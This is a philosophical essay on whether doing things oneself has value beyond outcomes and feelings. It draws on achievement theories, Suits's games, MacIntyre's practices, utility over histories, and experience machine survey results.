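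Now suppose that the stranger is a genius who saw the answer over lunch. On Bradford's account, this was hardly an achievement for the stranger, although it would have been one for almost anybody else. She says the same of a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice without effort. On Dunkle's measure, the stranger gets full credit, because the average researcher would have needed decades. But so does a treasure hunter who follows a dowsing rod and stumbles on a well-hidden treasure, and Dunkle accepts this. By the same reasoning, a technician who cured the disease by spilling coffee into the right dish would have a great achievement. That result is a problem for a defender of the activity view, because the technician barely exercised any powers.

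Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, has a better answer to the case of the genius. Hirji argues that an achievement can test the limit of any of several human capacities, and that the will is only one of them. A violinist's ease can express a musical ability that years of practice have perfected. Hirji adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and writes masterpieces. His sister Judith has to fit her writing around the housework, faces ridicule for writing, and produces middling sonnets. On Bradford's account, Judith's achievement is essentially greater because she struggled more. Hirji finds her persistence impressive but thinks she lost the chance to write what she was capable of.

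In another of Hirji's examples, which is close to the cure case, a jealous colleague contaminates a talented scientist's samples, so she fails to find a cure for a rare disease. The failure isn't her fault, but Hirji thinks the scientist has been unable to express her ability fully, because that ability is directed at results.

Critics of genetic enhancement argue that, because difficulty matters, editing people's genes to improve their abilities could diminish what they achieve. Wongsamut's *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements* (2025) connects this argument to Bradford's account and defends that account against three objections. If Hirji is right, greater ability need not diminish an achievement, since an enhanced violinist could attempt harder music and still reach the limit of their ability.

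### Hurka on goals within goals

Thomas Hurka also thinks difficult activities are good, but he explains their value without appealing to the will. In his 2006 symposium with Tasioulas, he starts from Nozick's experience machine, where people never really reach any goals. He thinks they lack a "rational connection to reality", which consists of knowledge, where a person's mind fits the world, and achievement, where they make the world fit their mind without relying on luck. The best achievements involve reaching many other goals as means, just as the best knowledge explains many other facts.

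Hurka illustrates this with arithmetic. Each goal a person reaches counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose the researcher had to identify a faulty protein and design a molecule to block it, and each of these goals required reaching two smaller ones. The four smallest goals count for one unit each, the protein and the molecule for three each, and the cure for seven, which makes seventeen in all. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only seven. If the stranger finds the cure first, the researcher loses the seven units for the cure and keeps ten. Someone who produced the cure by pressing a button might get a single unit.

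The numbers are only a model, and Hurka would add value for variety and precision. The model explains why complex work is hard, since every extra step needs planning and gives the person another chance to fail. But the total depends on how one divides the work. A manager who split the project into fifty different procedures, necessary only because the manager said so, would seem to have made it a greater achievement.

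Hurka also thinks it matters whether the goal is good. He considers freeing a nation from oppression a better achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, and he admires Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. He concludes that if people could cure diseases by pressing a button, someone who still went through all the procedures of medicine would miss part of the value of practising it today, because they would not be producing "intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist".

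That condition causes trouble in the cure case. Suppose the researcher finds the cure on Tuesday, and the stranger would have found it later the same day. The children would have recovered anyway, so by Hurka's condition she loses the extra value of having cured them. Hurka could say that actually causing their recovery is enough. But a doctor who ignored the button and treated a patient by hand would also cause a recovery, and Hurka denies that this doctor gets the extra value. The value Hurka finds in the process itself doesn't depend on what anybody else was about to do.

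### Games when nothing needs doing

On Tuesday evening, the researcher could instead leave the stranger's paper unread and keep working until she found the cure herself. Bernard Suits defined game-playing in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", so by his definition she would be playing a game.

The full definition has three conditions. A game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. And the players accept those rules because they make the game possible. Hurka's example of a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine doesn't meet the third condition, so the farmer isn't playing a game. Before Tuesday, the researcher wasn't playing one either, because she would have taken any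 shortcut to the cure.

Suits retold Aesop's fable with the idle grasshopper as its hero. In passages quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026), he argues that the goal of work, like that of preventive medicine, is to make itself unnecessary. A researcher who wants to end a disease wants a world that doesn't need her research. Suits then imagines that all work has become unnecessary because machines supply whatever people want as soon as they think of it. He concludes that people would be left with games, and that playing them is the ideal of existence.

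Some of these games would look like present-day jobs. The philosopher John Danaher calls them "games by default" on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Building a house or doing scientific research becomes a game once a machine could do it instead, because anyone who still does it is choosing an unnecessary obstacle. Nick Bostrom has a similar idea, "artificial purpose", which Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*.

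Suits's conclusion is too strong. In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt quote a critic who asks why people in utopia would prefer football to a good book, and they observe that Suits asserts the superiority of games more than he argues for it. Reading a novel and talking to a friend needn't involve any artificial obstacle. Two friends who are talking, for example, haven't agreed to avoid a faster way of having the conversation. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if machines did all the necessary work, people who wanted difficulty would have to look for it in things that did not need doing.

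Danaher also discusses Christopher Yorke's objection that people might get bored. Yorke points out that Suits never describes the games that would keep people interested for ever, and he thinks even chess would fail, since people would have endless time to study it. Danaher answers that a game can be absorbing until people master it, and that they could then take up another. A machine's solution to a game might also be beyond human understanding, which would leave the game as hard as before for the people playing it.

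Hurka finds a second good in games besides difficulty, the love of a good thing for the quality that makes it good. Most players choose a game partly because it is difficult, so if difficulty is good, they have this love. Tasioulas disagrees in the other half of the symposium and holds that the main good in games is play. In *Games and the Good Life* (2021), Michael Ridge defends a mixed view that includes both difficulty and play.

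C. Thi Nguyen gives more weight to aesthetic value, and argues in *Defending Games* that achievement alone can't explain the many ways people play. In a 2021 symposium on Nguyen's work, Hurka agrees that play offers worthwhile aesthetic experiences but doubts that they add as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. The dispute matters to experientialists because, if the value of a hard game lies in experiences of grace or tension, they can count games among the best things in life without giving activity any final value.

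### Chess for sweets

Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) gives another reason to think that people can't simply receive what is best in an activity. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, he defines a "practice" as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that belong to the activity, and they extend their powers and their idea of what is worth aiming at. He counts chess and farming as practices, but not noughts and crosses or planting turnips. He also includes physics, chemistry and biology, so the researcher has spent twenty years in a practice.

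His best-known example, from *After Virtue*, is a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult uses sweets to persuade the child to play and to try to win. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, they have good reason to cheat whenever it would work. In time the child may start to enjoy the kind of thinking that chess requires and want to play well, and cheating would then defeat only the child's own aim.

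Sweets are an external good of chess, as money and status are for adults, because there are always other ways to get them. Internal goods, such as the experience and skill of playing a good game, are available only to people who play chess or something very like it, so an adult can't hand them over like sweets. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies this to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may still get the degree, but they miss the training in inquiry and judgement that comes only from doing the work.

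However, some of what MacIntyre calls internal goods can be delivered to others. The same post explains that he finds two kinds in portrait painting, the excellent portraits and the life of a painter. Only people who take part in a practice can have the second kind, but anyone can hang a portrait on their wall. Likewise, a cure is the excellent product of medical research, and patients receive it without doing any research.

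Nobody can get the goods of taking part without taking part, but this is also true almost by definition, and it doesn't tell us how much those goods are worth. Most people never get the internal goods of falconry, and nobody pities them for it. MacIntyre has a stronger case for having some practice in one's life than for having any particular one, because he thinks that practices call for justice, courage and truthfulness, which people need to live well. A researcher who gave up medicine for architecture would still have a practice.

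MacIntyre's distinction suggests that the researcher loses less to the stranger than Hurka's arithmetic implies. She has had twenty years of careful inquiry and all that she learned from it, and has missed only the discovery. If she had spent those years on the beach, she would have missed the inquiry and the learning too.

### What the parents want and what the researcher feels

The parents of a sick child want the cure and don't care who finds it. If sending her notes to the stranger would bring the cure a month sooner, the researcher should send them. Bradford can agree, since one person's interest in finding a cure is tiny compared with thousands of children's interest in having it.

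On this reply, achievement still has final value but has little influence on decisions in medicine. Achievement matters more when nobody else has much at stake, as in a hobby, or when the result will be the same either way. A researcher who understands this can be delighted for the children and still feel that she has missed something. If she felt only disappointment, people would rightly think less of her.

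A hedonist will say that she missed out on a feeling. If she had found the cure, she would have been thrilled, and proud for the rest of her life. But she could feel the same pride without the achievement if a kind assistant copied the stranger's result into her notebook and she came to believe that she had worked it out herself. Bradford objects that hedonism cannot distinguish this case from a real achievement. Hedonists will accept that but deny that it is an objection, because they think the real achievement would have been no better for her.

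When the researcher learns the truth, she will probably think that she never had what she was proud of, rather than that she has lost a pleasant feeling that was good while it lasted. Pride, unlike the pleasure of a warm bath, depends on believing that one has done something worth doing. Her reaction shows that she values the achievement and not only the pride, but she could still be wrong about what is good for her.

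Bradford also doubts that every worthwhile achievement brings more pleasure than pain. Twenty years of failed trials can mean a lot of pain for one triumphant evening and some pride afterwards. If the work was absorbing, a hedonist can count that pleasure too. But if it was mostly miserable, the hedonist has to say that the researcher would have been better off on the beach, even if she looks back on the discovery as the best thing in her life.

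## Whether doing can be counted as an outcome

People who hold the outcome view can say that the researcher who wanted to find the cure herself wanted two outcomes, a cure for the disease and a cure discovered by her, and that the stranger left her with only the first. Likewise, they can say that the climber who refuses a lift wants the outcome in which the climber climbs the mountain. This answer uses "outcome" in the wider sense that includes the doing itself. It is suspiciously easy, because it would work for any choice anyone made.

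### Slepnev's complaint and a reply to it

Consequentialism is usually the theory that the right thing to do is whatever has the best results. In his 2024 post, Slepnev uses the word more loosely, for the idea that everything a person wishes for is a result. He agrees that this fits some wishes, such as making as much money as possible. But he thinks it fits play badly, because people who are playing mostly care about the playing. He thinks it also fits badly with respecting other people's wishes, because he can say what he would refuse to do without having a particular result in mind. He complains that people who insist on results end up looking for permission to do what they already want to do.

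One commenter replied that climbing a mountain has plenty of results, such as making people fitter, giving them stories to tell at parties and changing how they see themselves. Slepnev thought that these benefits might explain how people came to want to climb, even if the benefits aren't what they want from it. That seems right. People probably like sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors to survive, but someone can want a peach without thinking about survival.

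Another commenter made the reply more general, saying that a consequence could be a process or the truth of any proposition, not just the state of the world at one moment. Someone who wants to climb a mountain wants it to be true that they climb a mountain. Slepnev answered that this makes consequentialism empty. A person could equally want it to be true that they always keep certain rules, whatever the results, and then even an opponent of consequentialism would count as a consequentialist. Likewise, someone who believes in rules could adopt the rule of always doing what has the best results. If either theory can be restated as the other, people reveal nothing about themselves by choosing one.

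The commenter then conceded that an action is not one of its own consequences, though they still thought that what people care about is things being true. A decision causes the climb, and the climb causes the sore legs, so someone who cares about climbing for its own sake cares about something besides the consequences of climbing. Slepnev called his own post a bit polemical and admitted that he goes back and forth on whether people can rewrite all their goals as end states. He also said that thinking in results had done a lot of good where the goal is easy to describe, such as removing a certain amount of disease.

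### Utility over end states and over histories

Economists and game theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the person prefers. One kind of utility function depends only on the final state. If *h* is a whole course of events and end(*h*) is its final state, the person values *h* at *u*(end(*h*)). Two courses of events with the same final state therefore get the same number. The climber and the helicopter passenger both end up on the summit, so their courses of events get the same number if we ignore differences such as sore legs and memories.

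The other kind of function gives a number *U*(*h*) to the whole history, including each step and who took it. Perea (2025) explains in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* that game theorists usually treat the consequences of a game as its "terminal histories", the complete lists of moves that the players actually made. A chess player can therefore prefer winning by a brilliant sacrifice to winning because the opponent blundered, though both are wins.

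A function over end states is a special case of a function over histories, one in which the earlier steps make no difference. Hedonists also need a function over histories, because they count the climber's pleasure during the whole climb, not only at the top. Similarly, one commenter thought Slepnev's post was obvious because everybody cares about not being tortured now as well as about what happens in the future. So evaluating histories instead of end states doesn't by itself give activity any value. Activity has value only if the function's output depends on who did what, and not just on the feelings and states of the world that the history contains.

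### Ten for the summit and six for the climb

Suppose a climber values being on the summit at 10, climbing at 6, and the effort at −4. Climbing the mountain scores 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 and getting a lift scores 10, so the climber chooses to climb. Two small changes to the numbers would reverse that choice.

| Values given to climbing and effort | Climb | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing 6, effort −4 | 12 | 10 |
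| Climbing 6, effort −7 | 9 | 10 |
| Climbing 0, effort −4 | 6 | 10 |

The person in the second row might have a bad knee. They value climbing as much as the first person does, but their dislike of the effort outweighs that value. The person in the third row places no value on climbing, so they will take the lift whenever climbing involves any unwelcome effort. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell these two people apart.

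The summit adds 10 to both options, so it makes no difference to the choice, and the same would be true if it added 1,000. The climber should climb if they value climbing more than they mind the effort, and otherwise take the lift. Someone who refuses a lift may therefore still care enormously about getting to the top.

The summit does affect the choice when the weather is doubtful. Suppose the lift is certain to reach the top, but the climber has only a chance *p* of getting there on foot. If a failed climb still has the full value of climbing, it scores 6 − 4 = 2, and setting out on foot is worth 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 10*p*. This is more than the lift's 10 when *p* is above 80 per cent. If climbing has value only when the climber reaches the top, a failed climb scores −4, setting out is worth 12*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 4, and *p* has to be above 87.5 per cent. At a chance of 85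 per cent, defenders of activity who value failed attempts would therefore climb, while those who value only successful climbs would take the lift.

### The carver of table legs

One objection is that a person who cares about doing might go round in circles. For someone whose utility function covers only end states, going from A to B to C and back to A wastes effort, because the gains and losses add up to zero. But someone who walks round a lake and ends up back at the car park has wasted nothing if they wanted a walk. As one commenter told Slepnev, the objection assumes that only the final state matters, which Slepnev denies.

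A real fault looks similar. Someone who has A might prefer owning B to A, C to B, and A to C, and pay a little for each exchange. After three exchanges they have A again and less money. They have gone wrong because they wanted the goods and got nothing out of the exchanging.

Slepnev illustrates the worry about circles with Greg Egan's carver, whom he remembers as making himself forget each bout of carving so that he could enjoy the next. In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), however, the carver doesn't erase his memory to enjoy the work. The carver, Peer, is a software copy of a man and may live for ever. He has made 162,329 table legs and stored them in a warehouse. A program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random every few decades. Before woodwork, he contributed to group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years.

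His partner Kate thinks his work "would bore the stupidest factory robot to death", and warns that he will eventually end up back where he started. Peer replies that he can always find something new. At worst, he could think about the number one for a hundred years, then the number two for another hundred, and so on. When she asks why he can't let himself get bored, he answers that her dissatisfaction is as deliberate and arbitrary as anything he imposes on himself.

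In *Complex Novelty*, an essay from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the table-leg passage "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one leg if it taught him something that wasn't obvious, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others. Yudkowsky thinks Peer might as well have made himself enjoy noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a "limbless eyeless blob" in permanent ecstasy. Slepnev's blob is a warning to people who value only receiving, but Yudkowsky thinks a life full of doing can be just as bad. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table, and defended the pleasure of doing things without having to learn from them. The reader has a point about ordinary hobbies, since someone who bakes the same loaf every Sunday learns very little from it.

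A function over histories can express either opinion. If every leg is worth 1, Peer's total is 162,329 and rising. If the first leg is worth 1, the second a half, the third a third and so on, his total is about 12.6, and reaching his goal of 200,000 legs would add only about 0.2. A person with the second function would have switched to something else long ago, without an exoself making them do so.

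Peer's life seems bad because nobody needs the table legs he makes and a random process chose his passion for him. Circularity has little to do with it. His life would be no better if his exoself had made him long for a particular result. It more or less has, because he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching his two hundred thousandth leg. He is therefore a poor example of someone who cares only about the process.

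### Who chose the chair

Amartya Sen worked out a version of the reply to Slepnev long before the post. In a 1997 article on maximizing, he imagines a guest at a garden party who notices the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host led them to it, but if left to choose, they may leave it for someone else and take a worse one. Sen calls the final arrangement of guests and chairs the "culmination outcome". The "comprehensive outcome" also includes how the arrangement came about, including who made the choice.

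Sen concludes that the guest may well be maximizing, as long as we count comprehensive outcomes, even though they can look inconsistent for liking the best chair most and not taking it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best chair is worth 5, a worse one is worth 2, and grabbing the best chair takes away 8 for embarrassment or bad manners. Being led to the best chair then scores 5, taking the worse one scores 2, and grabbing the best one scores −3.

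The guest would rather be given the chair than take it, so their own action makes things worse here. Someone can therefore care a great deal about who acted without wanting to do the thing themselves.

Keleher explains Sen's related distinction between two kinds of success in achieving goals. "Realized agency success" occurs whenever a person's goals come about, whether or not they helped bring them about. "Instrumental agency success" is the subset of these cases in which they played some part. The first kind includes the cake that Bailey baked for Alex by mistake. Keleher objects to calling this agency, but Alex may still be pleased about the cake, and a function over end states records nothing else.

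Keleher also gives a good example of activity that almost nobody wants. People who post a letter don't wish to decide which van collects it or which airport it passes through, and their lives would be worse if they had to. Nearly everyone is content just to receive this service, though the same person can still want to climb a mountain themselves.

### Changing who acted

These cases suggest a way to test whether someone values only receiving. The test compares any history in which the person does something with one in which somebody else does it and everything else stays the same. If the person is indifferent between the two, their own activity has no value for them in that case. If they are indifferent between every such pair, they value only experiences and outcomes in the narrow sense. This is not quite the same as valuing only receiving, since a parent's wish can come true without the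 parent receiving anything.

An actual choice between a climb and a helicopter lift doesn't isolate the value of climbing, because the climber also gets tired. Suppose reaching the summit is worth 10, climbing adds 6, and the effort takes away 6. The climb and the lift then both score 10, so the person doesn't mind which they get, even though they still value climbing. We could remove the effect of the effort by imagining that the passenger pedals an exercise bike in the helicopter until they are as tired as the climber. That trip scores 4, which is 6 less than the climb, and this difference is what climbing is worth to the person.

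Feelings have to stay the same too, so Dai's remark that he would love the experience of playing the piano doesn't settle whether he values the playing itself.

Memory loss can help keep the feelings equal without deceiving anyone. Suppose a woman recovering from a head injury finds a finished translation of a long poem in her desk. Either she or her sister made it, and she will never find out which. She knows that she was equally happy on the evenings it was made, whoever made it, and that her future will be the same either way. If she hopes that the work was hers, her own activity seems to matter to her apart from its feelings and its product. If she truly doesn't care, that is some evidence that her activity doesn't matter to her in this way.

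The direction of the preference also matters. Sen's guest cares who acts, and so does someone who wants their birthday cake to be a present from a friend, but both want the person acting to be someone else. Only a preference for doing the thing oneself counts as valuing one's own activity. One clear preference of this kind shows that a person does not value only receiving, but however many things they are indifferent about doing themselves, there might be another they do care about doing. Pure receivers are therefore probably rare, since someone who would gladly hand over their work, their cooking and their letters may still want to comfort their own child.

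### Wanting to climb and wanting it to be true that one climbs

The philosopher Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, thinks the reply to Slepnev goes wrong earlier, when it turns a wish to do something into a wish that something be true. He first presents the case for this step, which the philosopher Wayne Sumner calls "a simple trick". To want a book is to want the proposition "I own this book" to be true, and to want to do something is to want the state of affairs in which one does it. Desires are then attitudes to propositions, as beliefs are, but a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire moves people to make the world fit it. This account is simple, and it lets philosophers compare any two desires directly.

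If they also accept that desires explain what people do, then every action is an attempt to produce some state of affairs. Hurley thinks this view of action is the main support for consequentialism, and that it comes from outside ethics.

Hurley accepts that people can rewrite every desire in this way, but denies that the result is the same desire. He draws on the philosopher Talbot Brewer, who holds that the truth of "I go for a walk" is a condition of getting what the walker wanted, not the thing wanted. Hurley also distinguishes two senses of bringing something about. Everyone who acts brings it about that their action happens, but it doesn't follow that this is why they act. A person who tells a friend the truth out of respect brings it about that a truthful conversation takes place, but they are trying to be honest with the friend, not to add a truthful conversation to the world.

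Wanting to climb a mountain and wanting it to be true that one has climbed it differ in more than grammar, although in ordinary life both desires lead to the same climb. Suppose a man climbed the mountain while sleepwalking. If he had wanted it to be true that he had climbed it, he would have got his wish, but if he had been looking forward to the climb, he would feel that he had missed it. The outcome theorist can add that the climber must be awake and climbing on purpose. But to know what to add, they have to think about what it is like to want to climb, and translating that desire into a desire for an outcome was meant to make this unnecessary.

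Hurley says that respect for people gives someone a reason not to lie, and that this is different from a reason to minimize the total number of lies, even their own. Someone whose aim was to tell as few lies as possible should tell one now if it would save them from telling two next week, but an honest person would not reason like that. A climber might, since someone can take a lift today to be fresh for two climbs at the weekend without valuing climbing any less. So treating doing as an outcome distorts honesty, and probably friendship, more than it distorts a hobby.

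Hurley's distinction also helps the activity view answer the charge of self-absorption. The charge applies much more to wishing it to be true that *I* climbed Everest than to wanting to climb it. The first wish can be rather vain, and the person may think mostly about the photograph, whereas someone who wants to climb is thinking about the rock and the weather.

### What a consequentializer can say

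"Consequentializing" means restating a theory that doesn't seem to be about outcomes as a ranking of outcomes. The best defence of it in this debate makes only the modest claim that a utility function can summarise which options a person would choose without describing their thoughts or explaining their choices. Hurley largely accepts this use. He allows that a model which only predicts choices doesn't assume that people act in order to produce outcomes.

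The modest version may still seem open to Slepnev's charge of emptiness, because any choice could be made to fit if the list of consequences can grow whenever someone makes an awkward one. Perea gives an example in which the list does grow. You decide to leave during an argument with your friend Barbara, and you would slam the door only if you thought she would have shouted at you had you stayed. Counting only what people actually do gives four consequences, and your choice between slamming the door and closing it gently then depends on something that isn't on the list. Your preference fits once the list also includes what Barbara would have done, which brings it to six. Perea follows the economist Peter Hammond, who argued that consequences should include everything the decision-maker might care about.

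But once the list is fixed, Perea's definition lets a person's ranking of two plans depend only on how likely each plan makes each consequence. If your list has only the four items, your belief about whether Barbara would have shouted if you had stayed must not affect how you leave.

A utility function also requires the strengths of a person's preferences to add up. If the climb beats the lift by 2 and the lift beats staying at home by 10, the climb must beat staying at home by exactly 12. Perea constructs a three-player game in which one player meets the first requirement but not this one. The two requirements are therefore separate, and a person could fail them.

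Slepnev is right about the extreme case, in which the list describes every plan in full. No two plans would then share a consequence, so the first requirement would forbid nothing. Even then, a person with a utility function would have to respond consistently to changes in the odds, as the climber did with the weather. The consequentializer can avoid the charge by saying in advance what is on the list. A person's later choices could then disprove a claim such as "I care about reaching the summit and about climbing, but not about who watches."

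This defence works for description but not for explanation. A consequentializer can describe the honest person's refusal to tell one lie now by giving that lie a penalty large enough to match what the honest person does. But the penalty is that large only because the honest person refuses to lie, so it can't also be the reason for the refusal. Hurley criticizes the stronger theory, on which the ranking of outcomes explains why an action is right, and the modest defence doesn't protect that theory.

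### Where the six comes from

If a person's utility function is defined over histories, refusing the quicker way up isn't irrational. The climber can rank their options consistently, weigh the odds, and change their mind when the effort becomes too great. The lift is the efficient way to reach the summit, but taking it isn't climbing the mountain, and the theory of rational choice doesn't determine which of the two a person should want. The same reasoning protects Dai, because a function that gives 0 to doing philosophy and a great deal to having the answers is also consistent. Slepnev therefore can't show by logic alone that it leads anywhere bad.

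The theory doesn't explain why climbing should be worth 6. An economist can estimate the number, since someone who climbs when the effort has a disutility of 4 and takes the lift when it is 7 must value climbing somewhere in between. But people can use the same function while disagreeing about why climbing is good for the climber, or whether it is. A hedonist will say that the 6 stands for enjoyment, Bradford would trace at least part of it to the exercise of will and reason, and a sceptic could say that the climber is mistaken about their own good and would be better off in the helicopter.

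People who answer Slepnev by widening "outcome" have therefore conceded more than they may have meant to. The outcome view was interesting for its claim that it doesn't matter who brings things about. If "I climb the mountain" is one of the outcomes that matter, then it does matter, and their only remaining disagreement with the activity view is about words. To disagree about the climber, they have to claim that climbing deserves a 0 once we have counted its feelings and results. That is a claim about value, and they need an argument for it, such as Crisp's suggestion that evolution left people with an exaggerated respect for accomplishment.

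## Surveys and experiments on what people choose

Someone who gives climbing a value of 6 should be willing to give up some money, time or pleasure for it, and researchers can try to measure how much. Many have used Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which people give up pleasure if they stay in the real world. Others have run experiments in which people can pay to make their own decisions, or in which everyone handles the same object but only some people build it.

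### The machine in reverse

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality.

Some of the students had weak reasons for staying out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who stayed out rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Weijers also excluded the 10 per cent who showed an overactive imagination, including some who found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia reasonably objects to this exclusion because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

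In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a test of the reverse case, in which students imagined being told that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake. In one version, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), they could stay connected and forget the conversation, or "go back to your real life". The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose to leave the machine when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when real life was a maximum security prison, and half when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

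De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. The thought is that if people cared greatly about reality, nearly everyone should have left for Monaco. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025), adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

Each version had only 24 participants, so a few students could have changed any of these percentages substantially. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 per cent as the result of reversing the thought experiment, but that figure represents three students who were willing to leave the machine for a prison, and the prison must explain much of why so few left. A fairer comparison is between the 84 per cent who kept their real lives in Weijers's survey and the 54 per cent who left the machine for an unknown real life. De Brigard also tried a version which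 added that real life was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59 per cent stayed in the machine. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent stayed.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the thought experiment makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it. A preference for one's present life also may not be a bias. Someone who had spent ten years writing a novel inside the machine, and had really done the inventing and revising, would leave that work unfinished if they unplugged. A defender of the activity view could understand why they stayed.

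### Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking 77 students about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now live in one or the other for good. The students had to say what would be best for Boris "for himself", ignoring the effects on anyone else. Fifty-five per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's scenario.

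Weijers tested several intermediate versions, which show how much each change contributed to the rise. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added about 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added about 12 more.

Rowland objects that the machine offers Boris far more pleasure than reality does, so a person could think that reality is good for Boris and still think that the extra pleasure is better for him. Rowland therefore told 81 online participants that Boris would be equally happy either way, that the machine was safe and that he would not remember choosing. Seventy-three of them (90 per cent) said he should choose the real life.

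Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

The encyclopedia's other objection is stronger. If Boris loses nothing by living in reality, even someone nearly certain that hedonism is true should choose reality for him, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some value, but that value could be very small. Weijers's result shows that about half of a group of students wouldn't make a very large sacrifice for it.

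Both surveys also offer reality and activity together. Participants read that life in the machine *felt* like making decisions and striving for goals, "although you didn't really do these things". Those who chose reality for Boris might have wanted him to do things, to know the truth about his life, or to have real friends.

An earlier version of Weijers's survey happens to isolate activity. In 2011 the students read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", whereas in the later version the decisions were only apparent. Weijers reports that the scenarios differed in no other way. Of the 124 students who considered Boris's evenly divided life in 2011, 60 per cent chose the machine, compared with 55 per cent in the later version. In the scenario without the even division, the figures were 48 per cent in 2011 and about 43 per cent later.

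The activity view predicts a change in this direction, but the change is small, and with groups of this size it could easily be due to chance. The students may also have paid little attention to half a sentence in a long story. If they did notice it, they cared much less about Boris losing the power to make real decisions for the rest of his life than about his pleasure.

### Friends, work and a pill

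Relationships seem to matter more. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked 140 American adults whether, for their own sake, it would be best to accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyment and no illness. Forty-two per cent said yes. A further 101 people answered the same question after reading that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said yes.

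Two thirds of these people thought they would be better off in the machine, even though they could still have cooked, gardened and climbed mountains in the real world. This counts against the view that activity outweighs most other goods, but less strongly than it seems to, because many of the activities people care about are done with or for others. A parent whose children have all gone into machines has lost both their company and the chance to look after them. Learning that everyone else had accepted may also have made the machine seem safer.

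Weijers checked whether the way people in the first group described their own lives predicted their answers. Those who said they were engaged and interested in their daily activities were no more likely than others to stay out of the machine. Those who felt competent at the activities that mattered to them were slightly more likely to choose the machine, and those who called their lives purposeful were slightly more likely to choose reality. Weijers admits to "fishing" through many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so these two differences may be due to chance.

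Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that supplies pleasant experiences without changing how a person perceives the world. Only 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted the pill. Someone who takes the pill can still go to work, argue with a friend or climb a mountain, so the activity view predicts the rise. Other views predict it too, because the pill also leaves people in contact with reality, and taking a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. The 47 per cent who refused the pill must have had some other reason, since it would not have stopped them doing anything. They may have wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances, such as being sad at a funeral.

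Most of these studies used English-speaking participants. An exception is a 2021 study at a Chinese university, in which the philosopher K. Inglis described a world where every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual reality. Only 5.3 per cent of participants thought this a good future that people should want to achieve. Nobody in that world does anything, so it is closer to Slepnev's blob than Nozick's machine is. But nobody in it sees, learns or loves anything either, so an experientialist such as Kraut would also reject it. Because the question was about everyone's future, participants may have treated it as a moral question rather than one about their own good.

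### From people's choices to their good

What people choose may differ from what is good for them. The philosopher Harriet Baber, quoted in Maden's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* (2025), argues that the experience machine can't confirm or refute any theory of well-being, whatever people choose.

Weijers and Rowland avoid part of this problem by asking what is best for Boris, which is a question about welfare. Their participants could still be wrong. A unanimous vote is evidence only if the best explanation is that the voters noticed something true, and status quo bias, fear of technology or the habit of admiring hard work could also explain it.

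Answers also depend on how researchers ask about a good life. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested how ordinary speakers use "happy", "doing well" and "good life". Speakers applied all three terms based far more on a person's state of mind than on their outward circumstances. This gives experientialists some support from common usage, which Nozick's readers had seemed to deny them. But usage can't settle the matter either, since people may find it easier to judge a life by how it feels.

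Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine story to philosophers and to other people, and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others relied on something the story excluded or added something it did not contain. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the question was only about the person's own good.

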